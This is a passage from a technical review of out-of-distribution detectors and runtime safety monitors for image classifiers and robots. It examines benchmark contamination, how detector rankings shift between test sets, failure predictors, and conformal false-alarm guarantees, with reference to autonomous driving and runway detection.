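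Detectors have improved less on near sets, whose inputs resemble the training data, than on far sets, whose inputs differ more. Zhang and colleagues compared detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier trained only on ImageNet-1k. Replacing maximum softmax probability with ASH, which alters the network's features before scoring them, raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.957 on far sets, but only from 0.760 to 0.782 on near sets. ViM, which combines features with logits, scored 0.07 higher than maximum softmax probability on far sets and 0.04 lower on near sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mainly used far sets when designing their methods. A developer who chose a detector by its far-set scores could therefore end up with one that performs worse on near sets, which are harder.

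### Familiar objects in supposedly novel images

Many older test sets contained objects they were supposed to exclude. *In or Out?* reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of the common sets. Sometimes a whole category overlapped with a training class, such as "hayfield" when hay is a training class. Other images had an object from a training class in the background, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

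Counting images that contain familiar objects as out-of-distribution penalised better classifiers. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole, a familiar class. Its detector therefore accepted the image, which the researchers counted as a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 didn't recognise the pole, so its detector flagged the image and was credited with a detection. In a set of wildlife photographs called Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained familiar objects.

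Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured the effect on EVA02-L by comparing the full sets with the cleaned samples:

| Test set | Images with familiar objects | Miss rate, full set | Miss rate, cleaned sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB, easy set | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB, hard set | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |

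Cleaning eleven older test sets lowered the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%, so much of their apparent difficulty came from errors in the tests. The hard SSB set remained hard after cleaning, but its 24% miss rate is based on only 208 images and could be off by about six points either way.

Contamination can also make a detector look better than it is. Nearly 60% of the Places images contain something familiar, but the detector accepted only 25% of the whole set. It therefore flagged at least 34% of the images even though they contain something familiar, and the scoring counted these false alarms as correct detections.

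Until the relabelling, researchers used the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k as examples of familiar classes, although the images belonged to none of those classes. When a detector correctly flagged one, researchers counted it as a false alarm. At a measured false alarm rate of 5%, a detector flags about 2,500 of the 50,000 validation images. If it catches 35% of the mislabelled ones, about 230 of those 2,500 flags are correct.

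### How rankings change between test sets

Even with clean data, the choice of test set can decide which detector wins. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the average AUROC over 13 networks for two sets that people had checked by hand:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

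ASH-B, a version of ASH, performs best of the four detectors on OpenImage-O and worst on ImageNet-OOD. This is probably because OpenImage-O comes from a different source, so its photographs differ in style as well as content, and the newer detectors respond strongly to style.

In one of the paper's demonstrations, the detector ViM rated a photograph of an ostrich, a familiar class, as more familiar than 99% of the novel images. After the researchers zoomed in, that figure fell to 62%, although the classifier was still correct and 98% confident. In a larger test, all nine detectors tended to rate sketches of familiar things as less familiar than photographs of new things.

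Sensitivity to style is somewhat useful for safety because a change in lighting or weather can make a model fail. But it is not evidence that the detector will notice a new object on a clear day. It also causes false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and resampled images of familiar classes to the in-distribution set, the softmax detector's AUROC on near novelty fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

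A detector's performance also depends on the classifier. SCALE had the best average rank in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 classifiers. But on Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that SCALE missed 71% of the images with one vision transformer and 94% with another, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were steadier. For every classifier, one of them was the best detector on that set or within 2.3 points of it. But they have a serious weakness on simple artificial images. *In or Out?* found that, with a ConvNeXt classifier, both the Mahalanobis detector and ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image. A blocked or broken camera can produce such images. A developer could catch them with a separate check on brightness and contrast, but would first have to know that the main detector misses them.

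### What large pretrained models changed

The best evidence that detectors can recognise novel inputs close to the training data comes from models pretrained on very large collections. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 0.85. They raised it to 0.96 by taking a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection from which ImageNet-1k comes, fine-tuning it on CIFAR-100 and applying the Mahalanobis distance.

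They also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96, in an easier version where they had to remember only ten classes. They don't claim this is the best people could do. Still, a detector that performs as well as its designers on a hard pair of data sets is strong evidence that the method can detect novel inputs close to the training data.

The gain comes more from pretraining than from the transformer design. Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The kind of pretraining matters too. *In or Out?* found that networks pretrained on captioned images were among the most accurate classifiers but did surprisingly badly at detection, while a transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet-21k images did best.

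Newer work on pretrained models, such as *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), still uses NINCO and the hard SSB set as its harder tests. In 2026 results by Rozumnyi and colleagues, pretraining helps considerably on NINCO, where the miss rate is 59% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k and 17% for EVA02-L. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose images are even closer to the training data, the miss rate falls only from 80% to 65%.

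Vision-language models do better on that hardest set if they have a good list of things to compare the image with. The same team tested eight of them. Each detector compared an image with the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and, in most versions, with extra names for things outside those classes. If the extra names matched better, it flagged the image. Only the source of the extra names changed:

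| Extra names | Average miss rate, eight models | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 78% | 72% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 75% | 69% |
| Lookalikes of each familiar class, from a language model | 59% | 51% |
| Dictionary words and lookalikes | 59% | 51% |
| True names of the novel classes | 14% | 6% |

The team got the lookalikes by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each familiar class, which produced about 19,600 names. A developer could do the same for road users or traffic signs. The method's miss rate was 51%, the lowest on Fi-ImageNet-1k without advance knowledge of the answers. Longer lists helped only up to a point. With about 74 names per class, the average miss rate rose to 61%, perhaps because some of the added names also matched familiar images.

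The advantage doesn't extend to every test set close to the training data. On NINCO, the eight models missed an average of 41% of the images with the combined list, far more than EVA02-L missed with a conventional detector.

### Whether the novel classes were really unknown

A class that is not among the classifier's 1,000 labels can still have been in its pretraining data. The SSB and ImageNet-OOD classes all come from ImageNet-21k, and EVA02-L was trained on labelled images from that collection before its final training on ImageNet-1k. Vaze and colleagues noticed the problem in 2021, when a vision transformer detected new classes better than expected from its accuracy. The model had already been trained on categories from the supposedly unseen sets.

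It is less clear how much this overlap between pretraining classes and out-of-distribution test classes inflates the scores. Fort and colleagues compared two transformers with about the same accuracy on the familiar classes. The one pretrained with labels had an AUROC of 0.93, and the one pretrained without them had 0.89. Labels evidently help, but they might just improve the features in general. *In or Out?* tested the effect of overlap more directly and found no substantial difference between how much pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped with NINCO classes that are also in ImageNet-21k and how much it helped with the rest.

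A detector can fail to flag a class even if its underlying model saw that class during pretraining. A transformer that classifies images into the ImageNet-21k categories correctly identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals. The detector missed 98% of them, although it used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. That transformer was then fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include sea lions but not fur seals.

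Broad pretraining is a legitimate advantage for a car if people often photograph the new objects it encounters. It should help with a mobility scooter or an escaped horse. There is less reason to expect it to help with an odd arrangement of ordinary objects, such as the towed vehicle in the Waymo recall, which was unusual only in its angle to the vehicle pulling it.

Detectors perform better when they are given information about the novel classes. Supplying the true class names cut the lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k from 51% to 6%, though Rozumnyi and colleagues present that result as a bound, not as a usable detector. When Fort and colleagues gave their detector one image from each novel class, the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.987, and with ten images per class it exceeded 0.99. Zhang and colleagues found that training on outliers helped mainly when the test outliers resembled the training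 outliers.

Giving a detector names or images of novel classes is worthwhile for hazards that a developer can list. But a developer who can also collect examples of those hazards can test the model on them directly, and the detector's results are weak evidence of how it will handle hazards that nobody thought of. When a supplier quotes a high detection score on inputs close to the training data, a safety assessor should therefore ask whether the detector had been given names or images of the test classes.

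### How the best rates compare with the required 0.90

The worked calculation needed a detection rate of 0.90 to keep unflagged failures within a target of 0.002. The table below applies the best rates that Rozumnyi and colleagues report to the same example, leaving out detectors that had the true names. It assumes that all out-of-scope inputs are as hard to detect as the images in one test set:

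| Novel inputs resemble | Best detection rate | Bound on unflagged failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plants | 0.99 | 0.0011 |
| Cleaned samples of eleven older sets | 0.88 | 0.0022 |
| NINCO | 0.83 | 0.0027 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 0.81 | 0.0029 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.49 | 0.0061 |

The detection rate is high enough for the plants, slightly too low for the mixture of older sets, and clearly too low for NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. For the novel inputs closest to the training data, the bound rises to three times the target.

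Even these detection rates require a 5% false alarm rate, which few vehicles could tolerate. At ten images per second, that is 1,800 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. A threshold set to reduce false alarms would miss more of the novel images.

The benchmark images are also very different from what a vehicle's camera records. Most are separate photographs that somebody chose to take, whereas a vehicle's camera records the same object many times as the vehicle approaches it. Repeated views give the detector more chances to flag the object, but they may not help if it misses the object for the same reason each time.

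Testing on more images would not show a developer which miss rate to use. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew repeated samples of 655 images from the other test sets, and the miss rate on a given set typically varied by less than two percentage points. It varied by 13 to 16 points between test sets. A developer can therefore measure the miss rate precisely on one set and still not know whether it applies on the road.

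The NINCO paper acknowledges that its classes could not be chosen at random, because there is no way to draw a random sample of the concepts a system might meet. Vaze and colleagues warn against relying only on out-of-distribution detectors. Some of the novel inputs on a road might be as hard to detect as Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the rest as easy as the plants. Even with the best detector for each kind, the overall rate would then reach 0.90 only if the hard inputs made up at most about 18% of the total.

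## Testing whether detectors catch the model's confident errors

A detector that flagged every novel image in those tests and none of the familiar ones would still accept every familiar image that the model gets wrong. Some of these mistakes are confident errors, wrong outputs to which the model assigns high confidence. For example, a braking network might mistake a crouching pedestrian on an ordinary street for a litter bin with 99% confidence.

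*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs as related problems. It proposed using the maximum softmax probability to detect both, because this probability tends to be higher for correct answers than for errors or unfamiliar inputs. Much of the later research measured only how well detectors find unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that this measurement is a proxy for how well detectors find errors, and they tested how good a proxy it is.

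### What a perfect detector misses

The team used three collections of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of these sets contained only new classes, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar test images, and three came from adversarial attacks, which change an image almost imperceptibly to make the model misclassify it. Testing the 27 pairings on two types of network, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

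The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that never confuses familiar and unfamiliar images, and count how many of the model's errors it would reject. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median share of errors rejected was below 93%. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

A ResNet classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 55.2% of their brightened copies. With 10,000 images in each set, it made 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the copies. A detector that perfectly separated the two sets would reject every copy and accept every original. It would catch 88% of all the errors but also reject 5,520 copies that the model classified correctly. Images from new classes don't cause such false alarms, because the model has no correct label to give them.

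Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, a box monitor, maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and versions of the last two with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large feature values. The results depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from the scores on unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by those scores could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

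### How the result depends on the mix of inputs

The share of errors that a perfect detector catches depends heavily on how many inputs are novel. Let $q$ be the share of novel inputs and $p$ the model's error rate on familiar ones. If the model fails on every novel input, the detector catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{q}{q + p(1-q)}$$

The table applies the formula to a model that gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong:

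| Share of inputs that are novel | Errors on novel inputs, per 100,000 inputs | Errors on familiar inputs | Errors caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4,995 | 2% |

The detector is perfect in every row. Benchmarks often pair familiar and novel test sets of similar size, such as those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their results are closer to the first row. Driving on ordinary roads is probably closer to the last two rows.

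The detector catches a larger share of the model's errors when the model seldom fails on familiar inputs. In the worked example for the required detection rate, 1% of inputs were out of scope and the model failed on 0.1% of the rest, so a perfect detector would catch 91% of all errors. A detector is therefore most useful alongside such a model, and it can't compensate for one that often fails on familiar inputs.

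The percentage of errors caught is also a poor measure of the remaining danger. A safety case needs the uncaught errors as a percentage of all inputs, because that figure can be compared with a target. It is 2.5% in the first row of the table and almost 5% in the third.

### Separate monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues measured what real monitors contribute when a model looks for a runway in an image taken during landing. They used three monitors in series. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain (ODD). The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with the training images. If both accept the image, the model runs, and a box monitor then checks its internal features for signs of failure.

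The third monitor covers the model scope. Dario and colleagues include here any monitor that uses the model's features or outputs, because an anomaly there may come from the image or from the model's misinterpretation of it. Most detectors in the OOD literature, including the softmax and Mahalanobis scores, are therefore model-scope monitors, and the team argues that developers should judge them by whether they catch the model's errors.

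Their model is a small version of YOLOv5, and the test set contains 2,212 synthetic images. They count an image as wrong if the model misses the runway, reports one that isn't there, or draws a box whose overlap with the true box is less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. By this strict standard, the model gets 20.2% of the images wrong.

They then use three measures:

- Safety gain is the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
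- Residual hazard is the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share of all images that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so even a perfect monitor would have a safety gain of only 0.202 here. The last column below is the error rate on the images that the monitors accept, which is not one of the paper's measures but can be calculated from them.

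| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Input distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and input distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
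| Input distribution and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors halve the residual hazard, but mostly by rejecting a lot of images. An output that passes all three is still wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The input-distribution monitor is nearly useless for finding errors on this test set, since it rejects 20% of the images the model gets wrong and 19% of those it gets right. The model-scope monitor alone provides most of the reduction in the error rate of accepted outputs, and it reduces availability by only about a fifth as much as all three together.

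Dario and colleagues note that the combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the individual gains and conclude that the monitors complement one another, but this result doesn't show that each one specialises in errors the others miss. Together the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, compared with the 51% or so they would have caught if they had raised alarms independently of one another, so they overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

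The input-distribution monitor rejected far more images when the team had deliberately degraded them, but it still didn't separate errors from correct answers. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 96% of the images the model got wrong and 94% of those it got right. With the lightest noise, it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the model had read correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable if the aircraft can do without the model whenever they occur.

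In the heaviest noise, the model-scope monitor did worse than chance. It rejected 46% of the images the model got right and only 6% of those the model got wrong, probably because the monitor has nothing to check when the model detects no runway.

### Why the model and the detector fail on the same inputs

The noise results are an extreme case of what safety engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both a component and its safeguard. Detectors that use the model's own features are prone to it. If a hazardous input $x'$ has the same features as a familiar input $x$, then

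$$e(x') = e(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \;\text{ and }\; u(x') = u(x)$$

where $e$ gives the features, $f$ the model's answer and $u$ the detector's score. The new speed-limit sign with the lorry symbol comes close to this case. Real inputs seldom have identical features, but the closer they are, the likelier it is that both components fail.

A developer can multiply the model's failure rate by the detector's miss rate only if the two kinds of error are independent. If the model fails on 20% of novel inputs and the detector misses 20% of novel inputs, independence would imply an unflagged failure on 4% of novel inputs. If both fail on the same inputs, the figure is 20%. The bound in the worked calculation does not rely on independence because it assumes that the model fails on every novel input the detector misses.

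A second detector on the same network may not help much. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score, which uses features, to the softmax score, which uses logits. The combination improved detection of unfamiliar textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or the plant images. Since the logits are calculated from the features, neither score can distinguish two inputs that the features don't separate.

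Good training can make the problem worse. Developers want a pedestrian detector to give the same answer in sun and rain, so they design and train the network to ignore such differences. Li and colleagues point out that this goal conflicts with using the same network's predictions to signal a change in conditions. If rain had no effect on the network, the out-of-distribution detector would get no information about it. That is harmless as long as the network works well in rain, but the network may also ignore a difference that matters.

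A monitor with its own network or sensor is more likely to fail on different inputs from the model, but the two can still share training data or a dirty camera. Engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) said that when the monitor is safety-critical and the model is not, the developer has to ensure that the model cannot interfere with the monitor, which complicates the system. They also thought it unwise to rely on the monitor alone for safety, and one said that safety should come from the model and monitor together.

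### Scoring monitors on the model's errors

One response to these results is to keep the existing methods but evaluate them by how well they detect the model's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) does this on a large scale with a benchmark called FD-Shifts, which compares methods from four research fields that had mostly been tested separately. The data include wildlife photographs and tissue samples as well as the usual small images. The methods are tested on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes.

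Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate on accepted inputs averaged over all acceptance thresholds. Suppose a monitor ranks four images from most to least trustworthy, and the model is wrong only on the third. As the monitor accepts one, two, three and then four images, the error rate is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which averages 0.15. If the monitor had ranked that image last, the average would be 0.06. A more accurate model also improves the score. This matters because some monitors require changes to the model, and a change that adds easily detected errors could otherwise make the monitor look better.

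No method from the literature beat simple softmax scores across the realistic range of conditions. The table compares maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance, both on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are average errors per 1,000 accepted images, so lower is better:

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary test images | 14 | 21 |
| New varieties of known categories | 70 | 158 |
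| Corrupted images | 69 | 83 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |

Fort and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained transformer to match their own performance at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Here, the method performs best on that task but is outperformed on the other three. GRAM's results were similarly mixed in a later comparison by Krumpl and colleagues.

However, the softmax score is poorly suited to detecting confident errors. It does well on average because many errors come with low confidence, but it ranks a wrong answer given with 99% confidence among the most trustworthy. Part of the problem is easy to fix. Very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the most confident answers can't be ranked against each other. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the answers at the usual 32-bit precision. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC for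 separating errors from correct answers from 0.86 to 0.95. Detecting the remaining confident errors requires information other than the model's confidence.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also proves that the best strategy for rejecting inputs has to trade off finding misclassified inputs against separating familiar from unfamiliar ones, so a single score shouldn't be expected to do both well. For example, the model may well choose the wrong label for a photograph containing several familiar objects, so a monitor for errors should give it a high score, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs should give it a low one. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on logits could barely separate such photographs from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The 2023 paper proposes using two scores, which improved on two existing methods.

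Evaluating monitors on the model's errors helps a developer choose between them, but it doesn't make any of them good enough. It also requires labelled examples of inputs on which the model will fail, and the developer doesn't have these for hazards nobody has collected data on. Even a monitor that catches many errors may add little safety. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), a study of drones, found that some monitors did well on individual metrics but contributed little to the safety of the whole system.

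### Training a monitor to predict failure

A monitor can learn from examples of the model's successes and failures instead of learning what familiar data look like. The simplest version only removes the failures from the monitor's reference data. Guérin and colleagues used a ResNet that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the box monitor's boundaries. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

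Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, go further and train a second network to judge whether conditions are safe for the first. Their process has seven steps:

1. Identify factors that could degrade the model's performance, and ways to simulate them.
2. Apply these to clean data at several strengths and in every combination.
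3. Measure the model's accuracy on each degraded data set.
4. Label each set with a safety level according to that accuracy.
5. Split the labelled images into training and test data.
6. Train the monitor to predict the safety level from an image.
7. Test the monitor.

They tried this with a classifier for German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on 4,110 clean images. Combining five levels of haze with five of blur gave 25 data sets, or 102,750 images. The classifier was at least 70% accurate on 15 of the sets, which they labelled as normal operation. It was between 40% and 70% accurate on seven, for which the car would limit its speed, and below 40% on three, for which it would stop or hand over control. The monitor predicted the correct one of these three labels for 92% of the test images.

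This is a good way to estimate whether haze and blur have become too severe, but the monitor doesn't predict individual errors. Every image in a data set gets the same label, so "normal operation" can include a set on which the classifier misreads three signs in ten. The test was also easy. The team shuffled the images before splitting them, so differently degraded copies of the same sign are in both the training and test data. Both also cover the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. A monitor that always answered "normal operation" would be right on 60% of the images. Vardal and colleagues call the experiment a first demonstration and say that further work must use more realistic degradation and examine how the choice of labels affects the monitor.

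*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a monitor to predict whether YOLOv8, an object detector, has missed any person in an image. The monitor takes internal features from YOLOv8 and from DINO, a separate general-purpose image model, and turns each set into a vector of 64 numbers. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when YOLOv8 has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a meaningless input should trigger an alarm by default.

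The team set each monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on familiar photographs. They then measured the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The last column averages six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather:

| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual kinds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
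| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| GRAM | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| Failure predictor, DINO features only | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| Failure predictor, both sources | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On familiar photographs, the three OOD detectors were barely better than no monitor, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55 for separating safe from unsafe images. The failure predictor reached 0.93. This is strong evidence that a monitor can find errors that have little to do with unfamiliarity. The labels alone don't explain the gain, since the predictor that used only DINO's features had the same labels and did much worse. An ordinary classifier given both sources reached 83.7%, so combining them seems to matter more than comparing directions.

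Some of the improvement may come from rejecting crowded images. The test images contain four people on average, and one missed person makes an image unsafe. A photograph of ten people is therefore very likely to be unsafe, and the monitor could learn to reject it without detecting which people YOLOv8 missed. The published results don't separate this effect from the rest of the improvement.

The predictor's lead nearly disappears on the unusual images, where it averages 34.2% against 32.8% for nearest neighbours. ViM does better on sketches, and nearest neighbours do better on handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts its results. YOLOv8 still misses about two in three people in the images the monitor accepts from the unusual sets. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the monitor's speed for future work, and running two large networks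 could be too slow for a car.

Other failure predictors have had mixed results. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on how a network's activations change from layer to layer. Its average AUROC is 0.79, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for confidence scores. But the standard deviation is 0.25, so a result one standard deviation below the average would be close to chance.

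Robotics researchers have compared the two approaches on physical tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) classifies the monitors RND and LogpZO as OOD detectors, and SAFE as a classifier trained on failures. *ReAP* (2026) tested all three on real robots, along with its own monitor, which combines signs of failure so far with the predicted effects of the robot's next actions. The figures below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed attempts flagged and the share of successful attempts accepted. Guessing gives 0.5.

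| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RND | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| LogpZO | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| SAFE | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ReAP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

ReAP is the best of the four on every task, although its lead on the plates is tiny. SAFE does about as well as LogpZO on the plates and slightly worse than RND on the cubes, so a detector trained on failures does not always beat an OOD detector.

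A failure predictor is useful for errors that developers can reproduce. For a hazard that nobody has collected data on, it works only if the new failure resembles the old ones in the features the predictor uses. Without the predictor, developers would make the same kind of assumption about the model itself.

### Redefining out-of-distribution

A third response is to redefine "out-of-distribution" as beyond what the model can handle. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts an input as in-distribution only if it comes from the distribution of images on which the model's prediction matches human expectations. It sets the detector's threshold using correctly classified training images. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves more to the developer by defining out-of-distribution inputs as those to which the model "cannot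 or does not want to generalize". A developer could then treat an input as out-of-distribution even if the model happens to get it right, for example because nobody has verified that it does so reliably.

Guérin and colleagues also mention the option of calling a set of images out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a fixed limit. This is unambiguous once the limit is chosen, but it applies to sets, not single images. It could show that a camera's images have been getting worse for the past hour, but not whether the latest image is safe to use.

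Combinations of familiar features are a difficult case for any definition of out-of-distribution. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) describes two features that can each be A or B, with training data that contain (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) but never (B, B). He asks whether (B, B) should count as out-of-distribution even if the model performs well on it. For a runway model, the features might be low sun and a wet surface. Valentin proposes withholding random combinations from training and evaluating the model on them. A developer can do this only for features that someone has labelled. The method would cover the angled towed vehicle in the Waymo recall only if the labels already included the angle.

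The new definitions make the term more relevant to a safety case, but they don't make the inputs easier to detect. The first premise of the detection claim was that harmful untested inputs are unfamiliar in the sense the detector measures. If "unfamiliar" means that the model gets the input wrong, inputs that cause harm through the model's errors are unfamiliar by definition. But the detector still measures distances, logits or reconstruction errors, and the developer still has to show how often these reveal the model's errors.

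## Estimating the detection rate for inputs nobody has collected

A detector's false alarm rate depends only on familiar inputs, and the developer has plenty of those. Its detection rate depends on the novel inputs that the system will meet in service, and nobody has a sample of them. If $F$ is the distribution of familiar inputs and $N$ the distribution of novel ones, then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P_{x \sim F}(u(x) \ge \lambda), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P_{x \sim N}(u(x) \ge \lambda)$$

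Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that choosing a threshold that balances false alarms against misses would require samples of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. For the same reason, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* gives no numerical estimate for learned detectors.

Testing the detector therefore raises the coverage problem again. The developer no longer needs to collect every hazardous input, only a representative sample of the novel ones, but drawing that sample requires knowing what inputs the system will encounter.

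The best choice of detector depends on $N$, the distribution of novel inputs. Suppose each input is a single number and familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Flagging everything above 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If novel inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 3, this rule catches 91% of them, but if their mean is −3, it catches practically none. Flagging both tails, beyond ±1.96, catches 85% in either case but misses novel inputs that cluster tightly around 0. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general rule that the best possible score is the ratio of the novel density to the familiar density.

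*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends a proof that no single score can work against every distribution $N$ of novel inputs. If different inputs can share a score, some other distribution produces exactly the same scores as the familiar data, so the detector flags its inputs no more often than familiar ones. This rules out a guarantee that holds for every $N$. However, the proof constructs the other distribution only by changing the proportions of inputs that already occur in the familiar data, so it doesn't show that an overturned lorry would get an ordinary score.

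### What familiar data can guarantee

A developer can guarantee the false alarm rate with a conformal test, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse in detail. The developer sets aside $n$ familiar inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that played no part in training, and compares each new input $x$ with them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u(z_i) \ge u(x)\}}{n+1}$$

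If nine of 999 reserved images score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 10/1000, or 0.01. If the detector raises an alarm whenever $p \le \alpha$, it flags at most a fraction $\alpha$ of familiar inputs. This guarantee assumes that new familiar inputs come from the same distribution as the reserved ones, so it may not hold in winter if the reserved images were taken in summer.

The nominal false alarm rate is also an average over many possible reserved sets, while a developer has only one. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 reserved inputs and a nominal rate of 10%, the true rate could well exceed 15%. With 1,600 inputs it is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but at a nominal rate of 1% it could still exceed 1.5%. The relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of reserved inputs and $\alpha$ is the nominal rate. To hold a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within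 about a tenth of its value, a developer would need around 100,000 independent familiar images. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds for, say, 90% of reserved sets, but it detects fewer unfamiliar inputs.

A conformal test does not guarantee that the detector catches any novel inputs. A detector that assigned random scores would pass, flagging 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the test's guarantee as largely independent of the scoring model, which makes it convenient but also means it can't be used to estimate the miss rate. Bomatter and colleagues expect a poorer model of the familiar data to raise their detector's miss rate without changing its false alarm rate.

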